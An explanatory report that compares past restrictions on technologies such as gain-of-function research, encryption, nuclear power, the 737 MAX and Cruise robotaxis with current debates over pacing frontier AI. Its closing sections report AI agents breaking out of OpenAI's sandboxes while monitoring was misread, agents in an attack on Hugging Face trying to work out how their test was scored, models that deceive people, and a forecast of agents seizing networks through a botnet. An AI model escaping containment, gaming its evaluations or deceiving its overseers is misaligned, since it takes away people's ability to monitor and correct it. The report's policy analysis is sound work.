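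The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 made that question political. NIH had helped fund research on bat coronaviruses by the EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), NIH concluded that the project met neither the criteria of the 2014 pause nor those of the 2017 framework. Others argued that both should have covered it. There was room to disagree because the rules depended on what an experiment was likely to produce, which nobody knows for certain in advance.

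The government has since rewritten its policy again. In May 2024 the White House published broader rules, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace them within 120 days. He also ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended such funding elsewhere until the new policy was ready. This pause came eleven years after the first, and covered the same kind of research for the same stated purpose.

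The dispute has lasted partly because no experiment can settle it. With gene splicing, scientists feared creating a danger by accident, and they could test whether the hybrids were more infectious than the original virus. In this research, scientists are often trying to make a more dangerous virus. The open questions are how likely it is to escape and whether the knowledge is worth the risk.

A few years without a disastrous escape from a laboratory are weak evidence of how likely one is. Suppose each of 30 laboratories has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disastrous escape every year. The chance of no disaster in three years is about 91% (0.999 to the power of 90), but the chance of at least one in a century is about 95%. People who cite the good record and people who still fear a disaster could therefore both be reasoning correctly.

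### Strong encryption

For decades the US government treated strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, as a munition and required a licence to export it. Officials feared that foreign governments, terrorists and criminals would use it to hide from American intelligence agencies and the police. Much of the evidence was secret, so outsiders could not judge how much the agencies would lose.

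For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export encryption products only if they used short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days by trying values on his institute's spare computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so guessing a 128-bit key takes 2^88 times as long. Companies could sell stronger encryption in the United States but often had to offer foreign customers a version known to be weak.

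The Clinton administration also proposed a compromise in 1993, the Clipper chip, which would strongly encrypt telephone calls while two federal agencies each kept half of a spare key. Police with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could keep the encryption and defeat the part that gave the police access. Few people wanted the chip anyway, and the government gave up on it.

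Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a PhD student and asked the government whether he could publish it. Officials replied that it was a munition and that he needed an export licence for it in any form, even on paper, according to Quimbee's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. He sued, arguing that computer code is speech. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher wrote that the export rules worked as a licensing scheme for publication, which American courts rarely allow.

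The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In April 2000 the court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding it. The withdrawn opinion is not binding precedent for challenges to newer restrictions such as the Fable 5 order.

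Bernstein's case was only one reason for the change. By 2000, foreign companies were selling strong encryption and online shops depended on it, so the rules hurt American firms without keeping the technology from anyone determined to have it. The rules were still weakening security in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old, weak export-grade keys because programmers had never removed them.

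Of the four restrictions, the one on encryption now looks the hardest to defend, though the agencies may have gained intelligence they cannot reveal. Police still complain that encryption hides criminals, so the fear had some basis. But strong encryption also protects nearly everyone who banks online, and officials in the 1990s gave that benefit too little weight.

### Genetically modified crops

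European countries approved some genetically modified (GM) crops in the 1990s but stopped approving new ones after October 1998. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would block further approvals until the European Union had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. Europeans had recently been through the "mad cow disease" scandal, in which officials wrongly assured them that beef was safe.

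The EU's own scientific committees had assessed many GM crops and found the risks acceptable, but six countries banned particular crops that the EU had already approved.

In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that Europe had a moratorium on approving biotech products. The Europeans "categorically denied" this before the WTO panel, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, an account by the American trade office, USTR. In September 2006 the panel found that a moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003. August 2003 is only the month in which the WTO set up the panel. Approvals resumed in May 2004, after the new labelling and tracing rules had come into force.

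Both sides found support in the ruling. The Global Farmer Network supports GM crops, and its *Decision on EU biotech strengthens WTO rules based system* stresses that the panel found undue delay for 24 of 27 products and that the national bans were not based on proper risk assessments. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, which analyses an earlier draft, points out that the panel did not question a country's right to regulate GM crops strictly or to reject one. The panel's only objection to the general moratorium was the delay.

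The best defence of the halt on approving GM crops is that Europe used the time to write rules it lacked. *Cut and dried?*, by GMWatch, a campaign against GM foods, argues that without tracing, nobody could have quickly withdrawn a product that turned out to be harmful. Wanting to be able to do that is reasonable, but it does not explain why officials denied the halt. If they had announced a pause until the rules were ready, exporters would at least have known what they were waiting for.

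The halt cost exporters sales and may have done harm elsewhere. UNCTAD reports that the United States told the panel the halt had encouraged some developing countries to restrict GM crops and research on them, though it is hard to separate Europe's influence from those governments' own doubts. Europe never grew GM crops on a large scale. Since 2015 each EU country has been able to ban growing them on its territory, and nearly all of the GM crops grown in the EU have been one type of insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

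### Why gene splicing ended better

| | Gene splicing | Dangerous viruses | Encryption | GM crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Scientists, then NIH and Cambridge | US government | US government | EU governments and the Commission |
| Evidence of danger | A plausible argument, no accident | Accidents in other laboratory work | Mostly secret | Weak; scientific committees saw little risk |
| What ended the restriction | Experience, tests and competition | A new review policy | Trade, foreign rivals and a lawsuit | New labelling and tracing rules |
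| Main cost | Delay and expensive laboratories | Three years without funding for some work | Weaker security and lost sales | Lost exports and little GM farming in Europe |
| How it looks now | Cautious but reasonable | Unsettled | Mostly a mistake | Disputed |

Stating a condition for lifting a restriction helped, but the kind of condition mattered more. The scientists at Asilomar tied their rules to evidence about the danger, so new evidence gave them a reason to change the rules. The virus pause was to end once there was a new policy, which officials could write without agreeing how much risk was acceptable. The five European governments made labelling rules their condition, and Europe eventually adopted them, but labels could not reassure people who thought the crops were unsafe and were unnecessary for people who didn't. The encryption controls had no end point, and officials kept them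 until they had become impractical.

Experiments helped only when people disagreed about something an experiment could measure. Many Europeans objected to GM crops because they distrusted the companies selling them or wanted to know what they were eating, and more safety studies could not resolve either complaint.

Restrictions were also easier to impose when few people had to agree. In 1974 few laboratories could splice genes, and many depended on public money, so a letter and then a funding rule could reach most of them. By contrast, anyone with a computer could write encryption software, and the US government had no authority over programmers abroad. In Europe a handful of governments could block approvals, which made it easy to start the halt but also hard to end it.

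Four famous cases can't prove that these features cause a good outcome. Luck also helped in the case of gene splicing, because the danger turned out to be small. If the mouse experiments had found a dangerous hybrid, the same process would have kept strict rules in place for decades, and biologists might remember Asilomar less fondly even though it would have done more good.

Frontier AI shares some of these features. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and testers can check whether today's agents break out of a particular environment, as OpenAI's did in September 2026. But if agents fail to break out, that is weaker evidence than the polyoma results were, because agents, unlike viruses, may change their behaviour when they are being tested. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to work out how their test was scored. No one can yet run the experiment that matters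 most to people who fear a future system beyond human control, because that system does not exist.

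## What happened when institutions restricted a technology after it failed?

An accident shows that a technology can do harm, but regulators still have to judge how likely another accident is and what harm a restriction would do. They have sometimes restricted too much and sometimes too little. Japan and Germany shut down nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and the shutdowns probably killed more people than radiation from the accident will. The US aviation regulator let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after a crash that killed 189 people, and less than five months later a second crash killed 157.

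### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from one of its two reactors. Control room instruments showed the valve as closed, so the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing water. They cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Almost all the radioactive material stayed inside the building. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants, reports in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Later studies found no health effects traceable to the accident.

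After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped granting operating licences while it and a presidential commission investigated. According to the NRC's history of nuclear regulation, the agency ended the pause on fuel loading and low-power testing in February 1980 and granted the first full-power licence since the accident that August. It licensed more than 40 other reactors over the next nine years. It also required better training for operators, put at least two resident inspectors at every plant and made owners plan for evacuations.

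The accident showed that the experts' estimates were wrong, because the industry and its regulators had considered such a severe accident nearly impossible. They had mostly prepared for a large pipe to break, not for a minor fault that operators made worse. Investigators also learned that similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants and that nobody had passed on the lesson, so the NRC set up an office to review such reports. A pause of about a year to find and correct these faults seems reasonable, even though the accident released little radiation. Keeping the plant's undamaged reactor shut until 1985 is harder to justify.

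Utilities in the United States stopped ordering reactors in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, which people often blame for the end of nuclear construction there. *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* cites another cause: growth in energy use fell from 7% a year to 1–2%. Stricter rules after the accident did raise the cost of plants still under construction.

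#### The industry's own inspectors

The presidential commission told the industry to set its own standards of excellence. Within nine months of the accident, the utilities formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* by NEI, the industry's trade association. INPO sends teams of experienced staff, some from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant. It shares the grades with the companies' chief executives but not with the public, and the industry's insurer uses them to set premiums.

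Utilities had a strong reason to cooperate, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Most were regional monopolies and had little to lose by sharing what they knew, unlike AI companies, which compete for the same customers. Even so, INPO needed help from the government. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty, and a harsh INPO report the next year helped push out the company's leaders.

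American nuclear plants became much more reliable over the following decades. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the NRC's new rules.

### The shutdowns after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres, far above the plant's defences, but told the regulator only four days before the disaster.

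After the Fukushima accident, Japan's other reactors shut down gradually, without a single order closing them all. Each had to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and national and local politicians would not let them restart. By May 2012 none was running. Two later ran for just over a year, but lasting restarts began only in August 2015, under a new regulator with stricter standards.

#### What Japan's shutdown cost

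Power companies replaced the lost electricity mostly by burning imported fuel, which cost more. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated how many people died because they could not afford, or chose not to pay for, enough heating. The study used monthly data from 2007 to 2014 for 21 large cities, where most homes heat with electricity.

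The researchers compared regions. Before the accident, nuclear power supplied 44% of electricity in some regions and none in Okinawa, so prices rose by very different amounts. In Tokyo they rose by 38%. The researchers first found that a 10% price rise cut household electricity use by about 3%. They then found that a day below freezing raised the monthly death rate by about 0.7% compared with a mild day. Finally, they found that freezing weather killed more people when electricity was more expensive, while at milder temperatures the price made no clear difference. This supports their explanation, since a general decline in people's health would have shown up in mild weather too.

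They compare the result with other estimates of deaths from the accident:

| Cause of death | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation from the accident | 130 | Projection of eventual deaths |
| Evacuation | 1,232 | Count up to March 2015 |
| Dearer electricity in the 21 cities | 1,280 | Statistical estimate for 2011–2014 |
| Dearer electricity in all of Japan | Over 4,500 | Extrapolation from the cities |

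In the abstract of an early version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the researchers said that the decision to stop nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident. They left this claim out of the revised abstract but still make the comparison in the paper. Radiation and evacuation together account for 1,362 deaths, slightly more than the estimated deaths from the shutdown in the 21 cities. The shutdown's estimated death toll exceeds the accident's only when the researchers extend their result to the rest of the country, assuming that people there respond to prices and cold as people in the 21 cities do.

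The estimate also seems to assume that the shutdown caused the whole price rise. Prices also rose by 14% in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, so some of the increase elsewhere would probably have happened without the shutdown. Other research gives the basic idea mixed support. Neidell and his co-authors cite a study by He and Tanaka, which found that Japan's energy-saving campaigns after the accident also led to deaths, but in hot weather rather than cold.

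The study does not estimate the chance of another accident, which a fair judgement of the shutdown would have to include. When the reactors stopped, nobody could be sure that other plants were better protected than Fukushima Daiichi, so the early months of the shutdown are easier to defend than the fourth year. The government could also have prevented some of the deaths by helping poor and elderly people with their heating bills.

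#### What Germany's phase-out cost

Germany had planned since the early 2000s to give up nuclear power, but in 2010 Angela Merkel's government let the plants run longer. It reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in Japan, closing eight of the country's 17 reactors almost at once and setting a deadline of 2022 for the rest. The last three ran until April 2023.

After Germany closed nuclear reactors, coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power, according to *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019). The working paper used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open, then compared this with what happened. It put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from early deaths caused by the extra air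 pollution. *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a Marginal Revolution blog post that quotes the paper, gives the number of extra deaths as 1,100 a year.

In the version they published in 2022, Jarvis and his co-authors lower the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, but deaths from air pollution still account for most of it. They conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

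A rough calculation supports them. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at ¥21.5 trillion, or about €175 billion. For the phase-out to pay for itself at €3 billion a year, the closed German reactors would have had to cause a disaster on that scale about every 58 years if they had stayed open, or every 22 years at €8 billion. By 2011 the world's nuclear plants had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had two disasters of that size, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one about every 700 years. Two disasters are a very small sample, but the risk would have to be at least twelve times the historical rate to justify even the lower cost.

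The German study's results depend heavily on how it models a Germany that kept its reactors. If the phase-out made the country build wind and solar power faster, the study may overestimate how much extra coal was burned. Much of the harm also came from closing nuclear plants before coal plants, and Germany could have reversed that order and still given up nuclear power. Many Germans also objected to nuclear waste or didn't want to live near a reactor, which matters in a democracy even if it is difficult to price. The deaths from coal smoke were still real. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* quotes the researchers' view that the public has a limited understanding of how much harm air pollution does.

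### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an updated version of an old airliner, with larger engines that changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Boeing did not tell pilots that the software existed.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots counteracted it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. The same fault had occurred on the same aircraft the day before, but that crew survived because an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them which switches to use.

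#### Why the regulator waited

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this programme, while the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen. The arrangement is practical because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best, but Boeing also paid them and could slow their careers.

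The FAA knew too little about MCAS. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond in four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA. Boeing also changed MCAS during flight testing without repeating its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" among the committee's main explanations for the crashes.

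After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reminded pilots how to handle an unwanted nose-down movement and waited for Boeing to change the software. In December 2018, FAA engineers estimated that without a fix there would be more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life. They expected the fix by July 2019, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. The committee calls this a gamble with the public's safety.

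By the FAA's own figures, however, the short-term risk was fairly small. Its forecast of 15 crashes in 30 years assumed 4,800 aircraft, or one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying until July would total some 230 aircraft-years, which implies a roughly 2% chance of a crash before the fix.

The FAA's analysts had based those figures on the mistaken assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. If one in four failed, the chance of another crash by July would have been close to even. Boeing's simulator test was good evidence that the assumption was too optimistic, and so were the two Lion Air flights, since one had crashed and the other had needed a third pilot's help. The analysts' method was sound, but the test result Boeing had would have changed their answer.

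#### The grounding and the return

On 10 March 2019 MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March because they considered two similar crashes of a new aircraft in five months reason enough. The FAA, the US regulator, said on 11 March that it had no data that justified action. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after satellite tracking and wreckage showed that the two flights had behaved alike. By then most of the world had stopped flying it.

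The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months in the United States. The FAA lifted it in November 2020, after Boeing made MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, compare two sensors, limited how often and how strongly it could act, and accepted that pilots needed simulator training. Airlines also had to modify each aircraft before it carried passengers. European regulators followed in January 2021 after their own review, and Chinese airlines resumed flights two years later. Foreign regulators had previously tended to accept the FAA's judgement, and they took longer this time partly because they trusted it less.

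Congress passed a law in December 2020 that gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. The next month, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury later acquitted him. The FAA also became quicker to act. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the agency grounded 171 aircraft the next day, although nobody had died, and let them fly again once airlines had inspected them.

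### Automated trading

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes, then recovered most of the loss (FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*). Regulators said the trigger was a fund selling 75,000 futures contracts to protect itself against a fall in share prices. The fund used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time (WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*).

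This rule created a feedback loop. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though there were few real buyers. As prices fell, many firms' own systems stopped trading, and some shares briefly sold for a penny.

The timing suggests that an automatic stop helped to end the fall in prices. The official report, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), explains that the Chicago exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and that prices steadied and then began to rise when trading resumed. Nobody can prove from a single event that prices would otherwise have kept falling.

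According to the SEC (2010), regulators published preliminary findings twelve days after the flash crash of May 2010, and within five weeks had approved a five-minute trading halt for any large company's shares that moved by 10% in five minutes. In 2013 they replaced this with a rule that stops trades outside a moving price band and halts the share if its price stays at the edge for 15 seconds. They also tightened the older market-wide halts, so that a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index now stops trading for 15 minutes and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

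#### Do the halts work?

The whole-market halt was triggered four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that it had worked as intended and had not made investors rush to sell before trading stopped. The exchanges were not neutral, because they had designed the rule.

Two other episodes are less encouraging. On 24 August 2015, trading in individual shares and funds was halted nearly 1,300 times. The halts seem to have added to the confusion, because traders could not work out what some funds were worth when the shares in those funds had also stopped trading. In January 2016, China introduced a halt for the whole market, triggered by moves of 5% and 7%. Investors hurried to sell before they got locked in, and trading closed early on two of the first four days. China dropped the rule that week.

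Halts therefore seem to work when they are rare and short, and when the limit is far enough from normal price movements that people don't plan around it. Unlike most restrictions, they also don't depend on anyone's explanation of the problem. Researchers still argue about what caused the 2010 crash, and in 2016 a British trader pleaded guilty to manipulating the futures market on the day of the crash. The exchange's five-second pause depended only on the price, and it ended automatically, so a false alarm would have done very little harm.

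### Driverless cars

In August 2023 California let Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, charge for driverless taxi rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet.

On 2 October a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

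Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed video only up to the first stop, and officials did not learn about the dragging until another agency told them. They received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, with no end date. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

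Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play it, but a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing it clearly. Nobody mentioned the dragging aloud, though more than 100 employees already knew about it. The lawyers blamed bad leadership and hostility to regulators rather than a plan to deceive. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

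The DMV probably suspended Cruise in large part because the company withheld information about the dragging. The DMV had known about the collision for three weeks without suspending Cruise, and it let Waymo, Cruise's main rival, keep running driverless cars in the same city. But the dragging would have justified some restriction even if Cruise had described it at once, because any car in the fleet could have made the same mistake. Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the software. If Cruise had been open, the DMV might have accepted that repair and a short pause.

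Nobody could tell whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers overall, because the cars had driven only about five million miles without a driver, and Americans have about one fatal crash for every 80 million miles. The DMV therefore also had to rely on what Cruise told it. Cruise never resumed driverless taxi rides, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

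### Why some regulators did too much and others too little

A regulator that relies on a company for information may do too little while it trusts the company, as the FAA did with Boeing. If it learns that the company has withheld something, it may assume that more is hidden and restrict everything, as the DMV did. In Japan, TEPCO had already admitted in 2002 to falsifying safety records, and after the meltdowns many people similarly stopped believing any assurance that a reactor was safe, including assurances that may have been true.

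The visibility of the harm only partly explains why institutions restricted a technology. The Lion Air crash was highly visible, but the FAA left the aircraft in service. Officials could blame the pilots and the airline, and they described the crash to Congress as a "one-off". The second crash made that explanation much harder to believe. Fukushima was hard to dismiss from the start, partly because it happened in a rich country with a reputation for good engineering.

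As Hood's account of blame suggests, it also mattered whether those harmed by a restriction knew what had harmed them. Boeing and its customers could complain about a grounding, while people who died from coal smoke or in cold homes never knew that an energy policy had contributed. But even an organised industry can fail to stop a restriction. Germany's power companies fought the nuclear phase-out in court and obtained about €2.4 billion in compensation, but could not keep their plants open.

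The cases perhaps differed most in what replaced the restricted technology, which a regulator will miss by looking only at the technology that failed. Passengers who could not fly on a 737 MAX took other airliners that were at least as safe, so that grounding was expensive but probably caused few deaths. Germany replaced much of its nuclear power with coal, which causes more deaths per unit of electricity.

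Regulators also learn of one kind of mistake much sooner than the other. The Ethiopian Airlines crash exposed the FAA's error in less than five months, while Jarvis and his co-authors published their first estimate of the German deaths more than eight years after the reactors closed.

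## Are the responses to AI too strong, too weak or badly aimed?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, believes AI companies exaggerate danger to get laws that suit them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell believes the same companies are building systems that people may be unable to control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants development to continue, but more slowly and under binding law. They disagree partly about values and partly about facts that can be checked, such as how far Chinese companies are behind American ones.

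### The case that the reaction is excessive

In May 2025 Sacks said it was legitimate to worry about AI growing beyond human control, but that the hype had reached a level "that there's simply no evidence for," according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). By August 2026 he was attacking the idea of a federal body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that the delays would let China win.

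When Amodei called in September for a slower pace of AI development, Sacks told him to "go ahead". His argument, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), is that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field, so they can slow it down by slowing themselves down. He says they already have good reasons to do so, because customers want predictable models and a damaging cyberattack could bring enormous product liability claims. Sacks concludes that if they insist on a particular law first, they were after the law all along.

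Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins," as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers train on, has also stressed competition, warning that export controls push China to build its own chips. In 2025 he said he disagreed with most of what Amodei says about AI, and argued that developers should make the technology safe by working in the open.

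In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that researchers may improve models quickly, but companies take much longer to build reliable products, and people take longer still to reorganise their work around them. They therefore expect the largest effects to take decades, which would leave time to adapt.

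Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's abilities from its power. A very capable system can do little harm if people limit what it can access, monitor it and keep important decisions for themselves. They therefore prefer to make society more resilient, for example by repairing vulnerable software, and distrust policies that confine AI to a few approved companies, because these concentrate power and can make a single failure more damaging.

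### The case that the response is far too weak

At a conference in November 2026, Russell asked, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" Hindustan Times reports that he described the summer's break-ins as significant losses of control and warned that similar events could happen in financial markets. "Forever" is a hard standard to meet because even a small yearly risk of escape adds up over a century, as it does with dangerous viruses kept in laboratories.

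Russell pointed to a proposal that Finland and Norway back. In September the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister called for mandatory tests of AI systems before release, and for laws to keep any system that fails off the market.

Other campaigners want to intervene before such a system exists. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, summarised it in *AI #139* as the view that nobody should build superintelligence under anything like present conditions.

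Senator Bernie Sanders, who had called for a moratorium on new data centers in December 2025, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar on 3 September 2026, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. Other Democrats thought Amodei's plan was too timid. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna wanted a ban on AI that improves itself and criminal penalties, while Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted GPT-6 Astra withdrawn unless OpenAI could guarantee its safety. Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat in Michigan after proposing an agency that could order a shutdown and calling for a pause in frontier development "at an absolute minimum", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

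The best argument for banning superintelligence this early is that a ban may be useless once a system can resist it. But someone has to define superintelligence before anyone has built it. Scientific consensus is also a vague condition for lifting the ban, since nobody has the authority to declare it. And a ban on future systems would not by itself restrain the kind of agents that attacked Hugging Face.

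### The case for a slower pace under law

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". In the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, companies would use the time for alignment, testing, better operations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

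The second part turns this into five principles for legislation, which HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises in an otherwise hostile article:

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or organisations they license would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.
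- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as supervisors do in some banks.
- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would probably be exempt.
- An agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds and block the training or use of models whose safeguards had not kept up, even if the danger was not imminent.

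These rules would apply inside the laboratory, where the July attack began. Their effect on the pace of AI depends on the details. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed a letter asking the government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, as Fist and Khan note in *should we pace ai self improvement*. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, one signatory, Dean Ball, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's", which campaigners for a pause would be unlikely to consider a slowdown.

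#### OpenAI's proposed measure

In OpenAI's memo of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. They want limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and say these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold.

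They propose to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Let p be the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. Then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

If the model gives every correct word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. If the probability rises to 1/4, perplexity falls to 4, so a lower score is better.

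Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is easy to calculate and keeps improving after models reach top scores on ordinary exams. But companies can compare scores only if they use the same text, divide it into words the same way and keep it out of their training data. A model can also become a more effective agent through reinforcement learning or better tools without predicting text any better, and perplexity does not measure whether it stays within its instructions. OpenAI would use other tests as well, and wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor the model. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

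The memo also does not say who would enforce the limits. OpenAI was more specific in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which called for an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems and restrict their use.

### Does fear track the evidence?

In 2026 the US government acted most forcefully when the public evidence was thin. It forced Fable 5 offline in June over a jailbreak that was probably minor. After the far better documented attack in July, it settled for a voluntary accord. The contrast supports both Sacks's complaint that alarm can exceed the evidence and the campaigners who think the July response was too weak.

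Incident counts do not show whether the responses to AI are too strong or too weak. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 in March, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack during those 30 days, so people may have been more likely to report incidents. The number of agents in use has probably grown too, so the total could have risen even if each agent became safer.

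No incident shows how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, but the same uncertainty means nobody can show that the chance is negligible.

The July attack tests the "normal technology" view more directly. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that ordinary security measures should contain agents, and people did stop the agents once they knew what was happening. However, OpenAI already had sandboxes and monitoring, and its agents broke out of the sandboxes while staff misread the monitoring. The next year or two should provide better evidence if companies publish the number of break-outs per million runs, counted in the same way. A rate that falls as models improve would support Narayanan and Kapoor, while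 continued escapes from well-run environments would support Russell.

Amodei worries that by some time between March and September 2027, a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testers could check this forecast by measuring how close agents come to taking over a sealed copy of a large network. If agents still fall far short in late 2027, that would count against his timetable, though not against the danger in general.

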